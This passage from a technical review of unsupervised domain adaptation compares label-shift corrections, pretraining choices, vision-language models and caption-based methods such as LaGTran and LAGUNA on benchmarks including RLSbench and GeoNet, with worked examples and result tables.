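3. Sample the target data so that every predicted class appears equally often. This is pseudo-balancing.
4. Run one pass of the adaptation method, such as DANN or FixMatch, on the two balanced sets, then return to step 2.
5. After the last pass, estimate the true target proportions from held-out source data and held-out unlabelled target data.
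6. Multiply each class probability that the classifier outputs by the estimated proportion of that class, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Steps 1 to 4 remove the class imbalance during training, so the method only has to adapt to the change in appearance. The last two steps restore the imbalance, because a classifier trained on balanced data underestimates the probability of common classes.

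Pseudo-balancing depends on the accuracy of the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier recognises 90 per cent of the shop's 900 mugs and 80 per cent of its 100 kettles. It labels 830 images as mugs, of which 20 are kettles, and 170 as kettles, of which 80 really are. If the program draws equally from the two groups, kettles make up about 25 per cent of the sample, up from the original 10 per cent but still well short of the 50 per cent in the balanced source. For a method that matched features exactly, the unavoidable error would drop from 40 points to 25.

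Step 6 is easy to do by hand. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a dim snapshot a probability of 0.40 for "mug" and 0.60 for "kettle", and the estimated target is 90 per cent mugs:

mug: 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36

kettle: 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06

The sum is 0.42, so the corrected probabilities are 0.36/0.42 = 0.86 for "mug" and 0.14 for "kettle". The label changes from kettle to mug because the image was ambiguous and mugs are nine times as common.

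If the source was not balanced, the classifier has already learned its class proportions, so each class's multiplier is its target share divided by its source share. If mugs make up 80 per cent of the source and 90 per cent of the target, the multipliers are 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for "mug" and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the other class. Classifier probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 then become 0.45 and 0.30, and the corrected probability for "mug" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

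For step 5, Garg and colleagues mostly used the RLLS estimator, which solves the same kind of equations as IW-DANN, with a penalty that keeps the weights near 1. They also tried MLLS, which starts from a guess at the class proportions, reweights every prediction accordingly, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. The third and simplest estimator averages the classifier's predictions on the target. No estimator was best at every level of shift.

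### What the corrections recover

Resampling and reweighting often improved a method's accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions shifted a lot, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions were stable. Resampling helped for most levels of shift. Reweighting helped every method when α was 3 or less, but slightly hurt BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student when the proportions barely changed.

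The improvement looks much smaller when averaged over all levels of shift. These are the averages for the 11 image datasets:

| Method | Uncorrected | Reweighted | Resampled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9 | 69.0 | | |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| TENT | 69.7 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| CDAN | 71.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

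FixMatch with both corrections beats the reweighted source-only model by 5.1 points, but it already led by 4.5 points without them. The corrections therefore preserve existing gains under severe shift more than they create new ones. TENT is a good choice for users with little computing power because it needs no retraining on the source and does very well with the corrections at α = 0.5.

The effect of the corrections also varies widely between datasets. On the tumour slides, they raised TENT from 82.5 to 88.9 per cent, and on VisDA they raised DANN from 69.7 to 73.2. On the satellite photographs, which come from different regions and years, they lowered DANN from 60.1 to 54.5 and CDAN from 60.8 to 55.2, while the source-only model scored 69.0 without any adaptation. Resampling caused these drops, as reweighting alone improved both methods slightly. Resampling probably hurt because sampling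 classes equally repeats the few images of rare classes many times, but Garg and colleagues don't examine this case.

For text and tables, much of the benefit comes from reweighting the source-only model, without any adaptation method. In detecting toxic online comments, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.8 to 89.1 per cent, compared with 89.3 for the best adapted model. In predicting income from census data, it raised accuracy from 77.4 to 80.0 per cent, compared with 80.8 for the best adapted model. Comparisons that measure the gain from adaptation under label shift should therefore include a reweighted source-only model.

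### Methods built for unequal proportions

IW-CDANN and SENTRY were designed to handle shifted class proportions on their own, but they often did worse than older methods with the two corrections. IW-CDANN, which weights source classes inside the matching step, averaged 71.5 per cent on images, barely above plain CDAN and below corrected CDAN. Weighting and resampling aim at the same balance in theory, but Garg and colleagues point to evidence that resampling keeps working in very large networks after long training, while weights on the training loss have little effect because such networks fit every training image anyway.

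SENTRY averaged 66.1 per cent in Garg and colleagues' tests, below the source-only model. This seems at odds with its lead on Office-Home RS-UT, but the two tests differ in several ways. Prabhu and colleagues started from a trained source-only model, whereas Garg and colleagues used SENTRY's full objective from the beginning and found training unstable, especially without pretrained weights. On the BREEDS datasets, where they avoided ImageNet weights, SENTRY fell as much as 19 points below the source-only model. Those results lower its average but are weak evidence of how it performs from a good starting point.

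Batch size also mattered. The main RLSbench runs on Office-Home used batches of 96 images, and the SENTRY paper used 16. When Garg and colleagues repeated the runs with 16, both SENTRY and FixMatch improved. Here are the results from product pictures to real-world photographs:

| Method | Unchanged | α = 10 | α = 3 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.4 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
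| FixMatch, resampled | 74.7 | 74.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| SENTRY | 78.1 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 65.3 |

SENTRY leads while the class proportions are close to the original and falls behind as they become extreme. Its reward for varied predictions probably contributes to this decline, because it pushes the model to use many classes even when the target contains few. When adapting from product pictures to the Art domain, however, SENTRY averaged 61.8 per cent against 56.6 for resampled FixMatch, so resampling doesn't always make FixMatch the better choice.

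### Simulated shifts and a violated assumption

With many classes, a low α skews the target more than the mug-and-kettle example suggests. If a dataset has 65 equally common classes, as Office-Home roughly does, and α is 0.5, two images picked at random from the target belong to the same class about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original dataset. The target then consists mostly of one or two classes. Few users face this, except those whose images all show one kind of object.

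Such targets also leave few images for testing. With held-out product pictures as the target, SENTRY scored 83.3 per cent at α = 1 and 87.5 at α = 0.5, the scores that five correct out of six and seven out of eight would give. Some Office-Home test sets at these settings were probably tiny, so the sharp differences in the last columns of the table above are weak evidence. VisDA and CIFAR-10 have fewer classes and far more images per class, so their results should be steadier.

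RLSbench and the long-tailed test sets also measure accuracy differently. Garg and colleagues report top-1 accuracy, while Tan and colleagues and Prabhu and colleagues report the per-class average. Reweighting favours common classes, so it can raise top-1 accuracy and lower the per-class average. Suppose it raises the share of mugs that the shop's classifier recognises from 90 to 99 per cent, but lowers the share of kettles from 80 to 40 per cent. On 900 mugs and 100 kettles, top-1 accuracy rises from 89 to 93 per cent, and the per-class average falls from 85 to about 70. A user who cares equally about every class should resample but not reweight.

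A deeper weakness of the estimators is that RLLS and MLLS assume pure label shift, which most pairs in RLSbench violate by design. For the shop whose customers own unfamiliar mugs, the equations give a mug share of about 51 per cent instead of 90. The ambiguous snapshot above would then keep its wrong label, because 0.60 × 0.49 is still larger than 0.40 × 0.51. In the image and table experiments, adapted classifiers gave better estimates of the class proportions than source-only ones under most shifts, which suggests that adaptation and reweighting support each other. On text, the source-only classifier gave slightly better estimates.

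It is also unclear how small a change in appearance has to be for the estimates to hold. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether a real pair of datasets stays within the limits of relaxed label shift. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) suggests, from visual inspection, that even CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later set of similar photographs, may already differ too much, so it simulates its own controlled shifts.

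Stopping training at the best source accuracy, as a user must, also lowered accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables compared with stopping at the best target accuracy. The loss on images grew as the class proportions moved further from the source. These losses are as large as many of the gains from the two corrections.

Artificially resampling the target also leaves out any link between how common a class is and how it looks. In another country, for example, outdoor markets may be more common and also look different. Correcting the class proportions would address only part of that shift, and results on GeoNet's balanced subset indicate that it is the smaller part.

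Some researchers think the training data of large pretrained models is broad enough to cover most target images, so class proportions may be the main thing left to correct. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) leaves CLIP, a model trained on images and text from many sources, unchanged. It estimates the target proportions with a method related to MLLS as images arrive, then reweights the predictions. The argument is plausible for everyday photographs, but the training data may not cover homes and streets that few people photograph well enough for it to hold there.

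## Do stronger pretraining, captions or target labels close the geographic gap?

In *Tell, Don't Show!*, Kalluri and colleagues suggest that adaptation methods fail on GeoNet partly because they work from pixels alone. Unlabelled photographs of Asian mailboxes don't come with the word "mailbox", and no adaptation loss can supply it. On this view, the model needs more information, which could come from pretraining on a broader collection, text attached to the images, or labels on some target images.

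### Fine-tuning larger pretrained models

In *GeoNet*, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether broader pretraining is enough to close the geographic gap. They took pretrained networks, trained them further ("fine-tuned" them) on labelled images from the USA, and tested them on images from Asia. They also fine-tuned a copy of each on labelled Asian images to get a target-supervised score for every network.

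The networks were a ResNet-50 and vision transformers of three sizes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet with labels and others on ImageNet images without labels. The two largest pretraining datasets were the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP and the 3.6 billion Instagram photographs used to train SWAG.

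Stronger architectures and pretraining raised accuracy on Asian images. A small transformer beat a ResNet-50 of about the same size, and a medium-sized transformer did better with SWAG weights than with weights learned from ImageNet without labels. But every model, including the large transformers with CLIP and SWAG weights, stayed well below the accuracy it reached when trained with target labels. Kalluri and colleagues report these results only in a bar chart, so the exact gaps in percentage points aren't available.

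The experiment measures how much of the benefit of pretraining remains after fine-tuning on American images. Fine-tuning may remove some of that benefit, because a network that learns to recognise American kitchens can overwrite features that would have helped it recognise Asian ones.

### Higher accuracy, same drop

In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri and colleagues measured the effect of architecture by comparing five networks of similar size, all pretrained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet and then trained on source data alone. The table gives their results for scenes, with the USA as source and Asia as target, and the drop on DomainNet from photographs to clip art.

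| Network | US scenes | Asian scenes | Drop, USA to Asia | Drop, photographs to clip art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.17 | 36.12 | 21.05 | 37.01 |
| ResMLP | 58.99 | 38.11 | 20.88 | 36.06 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.39 | 40.30 | 20.09 | 33.57 |
| DeiT-III | 61.65 | 40.34 | 21.31 | 33.77 |
| Swin-V2 | 63.11 | 42.53 | 20.58 | 30.48 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin, a type of transformer, adds 6.4 points of accuracy on Asian scenes. None of the eight adaptation methods in GeoNet's original tests improved accuracy there, so a user who wants higher accuracy should change the network first. But the gap between the two regions stays between 20 and 21.3 points for all five networks. On DomainNet, the same change of network shrinks the drop in accuracy by 6.5 points, so newer architectures evidently reduce the loss from a change of drawing style but not from a change of country.

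Kalluri and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the drop as a share of source accuracy. On GeoPlaces it falls from 37 per cent for ResNet-50 to 33 per cent for Swin, but most of this apparent gain in robustness comes from Swin's higher source accuracy. They also stopped training at the best test accuracy, so all the target scores are probably a little too high.

### Pretraining on scenes

On GeoPlaces, the kind of pretraining image matters more than the choice among these architectures. Kalluri and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on one million labelled images from each of ImageNet, the scene collection Places-205 and the wildlife collection iNaturalist. They then trained each network on American scenes and tested it on Asian ones, with and without DALN, an adversarial adaptation method that uses the classifier itself to tell the domains apart.

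| Pretraining | Source-only | MemSAC | MDD | ToAlign | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.55 | 32.98 | 30.84 | 30.42 | 26.85 |
| Places-205 | 41.95 | 40.16 | 37.90 | 34.90 | 36.23 |
| iNaturalist | 31.53 | 29.99 | 26.79 | 26.81 | 24.69 |

Pretraining on scenes raised the source-only model's accuracy by 7.4 points. Adaptation then lowered accuracy in every row, by 1.5 to 7.7 points, so better features did not make adaptation helpful.

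Places-205 is an unusually favourable choice for pretraining, because GeoPlaces takes its 205 classes and its Asian test images from that collection. Kalluri and colleagues removed the shared images, but the network still learned from labelled images of the test classes, some of which may show Asian places. Pretraining on ImageNet raises a similar problem for BREEDS.

The gain does not require pretraining labels, however. Pretraining with SwAV, which uses no labels, gave 42.26 per cent on Places-205 images, compared with 35.76 on ImageNet images. Many unlabelled pictures of streets, rooms and markets seem to be enough. A team that works on scenes could copy this step without target labels.

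Adding more unlabelled images from the target region helps much less. When Kalluri and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled Asian images on GeoPlaces, adding more rarely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This fits the argument that the images lack the information the model needs, though it could also mean that these methods use the images poorly.

### Large models without fine-tuning

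CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning. It compares an image with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a castle", and picks the closest match. Multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, can also classify images without fine-tuning. Diko, Furnari and colleagues tested five of these models on GeoNet, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Semantically Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The table compares the two best with CLIP, as reported in *Tell, Don't Show!*, and with GeoNet's ResNet-50 trained on American images.

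| Model | Objects, USA | Objects, Asia | Scenes, USA | Scenes, Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on US images | 56.35 | 36.98 | 56.35 | 36.27 |
| CLIP | 53.83 | 49.84 | 54.34 | 43.41 |
| InternVL3 8B | 41.58 | 38.95 | 52.91 | 53.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.34 | 52.98 | 54.11 | 50.85 |

The gap between regions is far smaller for the models that never trained on GeoNet. Qwen2.5-VL loses about 3 points in each case, compared with 19 to 20 for the ResNet-50, and InternVL3 is slightly better on Asian scenes than on American ones. These results are some of the best evidence that broad pretraining reduces geographic bias, and they suggest that fine-tuning on one country brings much of it back.

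But a small geographic gap doesn't guarantee a high score. A medium-sized vision transformer trained only on American images reached 52.46 per cent on Asian objects and 44.90 per cent on Asian scenes. CLIP scored lower on both. Qwen2.5-VL, a far larger network, scored half a point higher on objects and about six points higher on scenes.

The other three language models averaged between 31 and 38 per cent over the four tests. These low scores may partly reflect how well each model picks one name from a list of 600, so they are weak evidence about what the models can recognise. All five models are small by current standards, and a larger one might well do better. GeoNet's pictures come from public websites, so some could be in these models' training data.

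### How LaGTran uses captions

LaGTran, the method in *Tell, Don't Show!*, assumes that images in both regions come with some text. Only the source images have labels. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict the class of each source image from its text alone.
2. Apply this text classifier to the text of every target image, and keep the predicted class as a pseudo-label.
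3. Train an image classifier on batches with equal numbers of labelled source images and pseudo-labelled target images.
4. Discard the text classifier. The finished model needs only an image.

Suppose a photograph from Osaka has the text "old castle, cherry trees, spring". The castle might not look like the European-style castles in the source, and an image classifier might label it a temple. The text classifier was trained on many American descriptions containing "castle", so it labels the photograph correctly. The image classifier then learns from this photograph what a Japanese castle looks like.

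Kalluri and colleagues chose this approach because text classifiers transferred better than image classifiers. From the USA to Asia, an image classifier lost 17.1 points and a text classifier lost 9.5. LaGTran uses no confidence threshold and no loss that matches the two domains, so its results depend almost entirely on how good the text labels are.

LAGUNA (Diko et al.) also labels target images from their text, but adds a constraint on the image features. It encodes the class names with a language model and records how similar each name is to every other. If "mug" has a similarity of 0.6 to "kettle" and 0.1 to "castle", its profile over mug, kettle and castle is 1, 0.6 and 0.1. Each region has its own reference point for every class in the image feature space. Training pushes the similarities between a mug image and its own region's reference points towards this profile, whether the mug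 is American or Asian.

The two mugs can therefore be far apart in feature space, as long as each is closer to the kettles from its own region than to the castles from that region. In this respect LAGUNA is more like contrastive pre-training than DANN, since neither LAGUNA nor contrastive pre-training requires source and target features to coincide.

The table compares both methods with PMTrans, the best method without text in these tests, and with TextMatch, which uses text more simply. TextMatch labels each target image with the class whose name is closest in meaning to the image's text, without using source labels, and then trains an image classifier in the same way. Every image classifier here is a medium-sized vision transformer.

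| Task | Source-only | PMTrans | TextMatch | LaGTran | LAGUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, USA → Asia | 52.46 | 56.76 | 49.68 | 63.67 | 67.39 |
| Objects, Asia → USA | 51.91 | 57.60 | 54.82 | 64.16 | 69.97 |
| Scenes, USA → Asia | 44.90 | 46.18 | 53.06 | 56.14 | 61.15 |
| Scenes, Asia → USA | 36.85 | 40.33 | 50.11 | 57.02 | 63.51 |
| Average | 46.53 | 50.22 | 51.92 | 60.24 | 65.51 |

(Diko and colleagues print an average of 65.40 for LAGUNA, slightly below the mean of its four scores.)

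PMTrans gains 3.7 points on average over the source-only model. LaGTran gains 13.7 on average and at least 11 on every task, and LAGUNA adds about another five. In LAGUNA's ablation on GeoImNet, training on text labels alone averaged 63.2 per cent and the full method averaged 68.7, so text labels account for about 11 of the 16.5 points by which LAGUNA beats the source-only model there.

These scores exceed those of GeoNet's target-supervised ResNet-50 on all four tasks, but this doesn't mean the gap has closed, because a target-supervised transformer would also score higher than the ResNet-50. Neither paper gives that transformer's accuracy in numbers, so the relative gain is unknown.

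### Whether the text contains the label

The size of these gains may depend on how GeoNet got its labels. Kalluri and colleagues labeled each Asian training image in GeoPlaces with the scene name they found among its Flickr tags. LaGTran's text for GeoNet combines the tags, alternative text and captions in the dataset's metadata. If these are the same tags, the text for every Asian training image of a castle includes the word "castle", in English or one of the six other search languages.

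On this task the text classifier may therefore recover the dataset's own training labels. LaGTran would then be close to ordinary target-supervised training, and it would be misleading to call the target data unlabelled. The test scores are still valid, because the final model takes only images as input and people labelled the Asian test images.

The leak is likely in GeoImNet too, but less certain. Its images come from Flickr searches for ImageNet class names, which usually return a picture because its title, tags or description contains the words. The text classifier's accuracy also suggests a leak. It reached 83.5 per cent on GeoImNet, which has 600 classes, but only 71.4 per cent on DomainNet, which has 345 classes and captions written by an image-captioning model.

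Kalluri and colleagues tested whether the text simply contained the answer by comparing LaGTran with two methods that use no source labels, TextMatch and nGramMatch. nGramMatch compares every phrase of up to four words with the class names and uses the best match. They reasoned that if the text did contain the answer, both methods should do as well as LaGTran. On average, LaGTran beat TextMatch by 8.3 points and nGramMatch by 9.3.

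This rules out the simplest objection, that anybody could read the label straight off the text, but the text could still leak the label. A fixed sentence encoder may fail to match a Hindi or Korean tag to an English class name, and a long list of tags contains many words that resemble one class or another. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled descriptions can learn which words predict the class. LaGTran may therefore be ahead because it is better at finding labels that are in the text.

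The pattern across tasks doesn't settle the matter either. TextMatch beats the source-only model by 8.2 points on Asian scenes, where the text most clearly contains the label, but by even more on American scenes, where people provided the labels. LaGTran's gain on Asian scenes is about the same as on the two object tasks. A direct test would remove the class names and their translations from the target text and repeat the experiment. Neither Kalluri and colleagues nor Diko and colleagues report this test.

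Captions that a model writes from the image avoid this problem, since the model never sees the uploader's tags. LaGTran used such captions on DomainNet, where it led PMTrans by 2.8 points, compared with 10.0 on GeoNet. Part of the difference may come from leakage on GeoNet, and part from the kind of shift, since PMTrans already does well when only the drawing style changes. Testing LaGTran with generated captions on GeoNet would help separate these two causes.

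Generated captions require a captioning model that already recognises the object. A model that describes a straw bed as a rug would pass that mistake on to the classifier. Diko and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL to classify DomainNet's sketches and clip art directly, and it averaged 78.3 per cent. LAGUNA, trained on captions from the same model, averaged 79.5 per cent. The captioning model alone therefore gave most of the accuracy, although LAGUNA produces a classifier about a hundred times smaller.

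If a shop's customers caption their snapshots "my new mug", LaGTran is still a sensible way to use that text, and it needs no text once the model is in service. But those captions label the snapshots, so LaGTran has information that image-only adaptation methods don't. Wildlife camera images don't come with descriptions, so this approach isn't available for them.

### What target labels would add

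Full target labels give much larger gains than adaptation from unlabelled target images. With GeoNet's ResNet-50, training on labelled Asian images instead of American ones adds about 23 points on Asian objects, using about 69,000 labelled images, and about 13 points on Asian scenes, using about 187,000. GeoNet reports results only with no target labels and with all of them, so it doesn't show how many labels are needed to beat the best adaptation method.

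LaGTran's experiments allow a rough guess at how many target labels are needed to beat PMTrans. Kalluri and colleagues kept the text of a random share of the images in both regions and discarded target images without text. With 20 per cent of the text, LaGTran still beat PMTrans on GeoNet. For Asian objects, that is about 13,700 pseudo-labelled target images, or 23 per class. Correct labels should work at least as well as labels guessed from text, so labelling those images by hand should also beat PMTrans. Far fewer labels may be enough, since 20 per cent is only one of the shares they tested.

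Labelling 13,700 images at ten seconds each would take 38 hours. Choosing among 600 classes would probably take longer than ten seconds, and some images would need a person who knows the region. This is still only a few weeks of work for one person, and far less work than labelling every part of a street scene. With the same number of images per class, a shop with 20 kinds of product would need only 460.

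Smaller numbers of labels have helped elsewhere. Ostyakov and Nikolenko needed only 1,000 labelled images for their gain in the 2018 competition, although that competition's scores can't be converted into GeoNet accuracy.

Source labels can also matter more than unlabelled target images. Kalluri and colleagues varied the two separately on DomainNet's photograph-to-clip-art task. Using all the source labels instead of half raised target accuracy by about 9 points on average across adaptation methods, while doubling the number of unlabelled target images raised it by less than half a point. They didn't report the same comparison for labelled target images, which would presumably help more per image than source labels.

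When Kalluri and colleagues built GeoNet, they found few Flickr images from many poorer countries, which is one reason they treated Asia as a single domain. Researchers would have to collect photographs from those poorer countries before labels or captions could help.
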